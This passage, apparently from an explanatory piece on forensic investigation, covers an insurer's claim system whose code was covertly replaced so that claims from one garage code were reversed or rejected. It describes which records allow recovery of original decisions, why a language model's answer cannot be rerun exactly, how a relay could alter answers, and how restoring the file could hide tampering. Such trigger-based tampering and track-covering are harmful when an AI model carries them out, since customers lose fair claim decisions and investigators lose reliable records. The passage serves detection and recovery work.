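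| Garage codes, delivered decisions and the replaced code | Which claims met the trigger condition, and sometimes the original decisions |
| Delivered decisions grouped by garage | An unusual rejection rate, but not which rejections were false |

In the third row, whether the insurer can recover the original decisions depends on what the replacement code did. If it reversed every decision for one garage, the insurer can reverse them again. If it rejected every claim from that garage, the original decisions are lost because approvals and rejections both became "reject".

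A language model's answer is harder to recover. Without the original tokens or the random seed, a rerun produces another plausible letter instead of the original. The investigator can calculate how likely the model was to produce the delivered wording, but an unlikely sentence may still be genuine. If the answer came through an outside relay, the insurer would have to ask the model provider for its record. If the provider kept none, the insurer can't prove whether the relay changed the answer.

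Finding the original file in place today also doesn't show that past outputs were unaltered, since an attacker could have restored it before the investigation began. If the insurer can't identify the altered decisions, it may have to offer a new review to every customer whose claim it rejected during the period.
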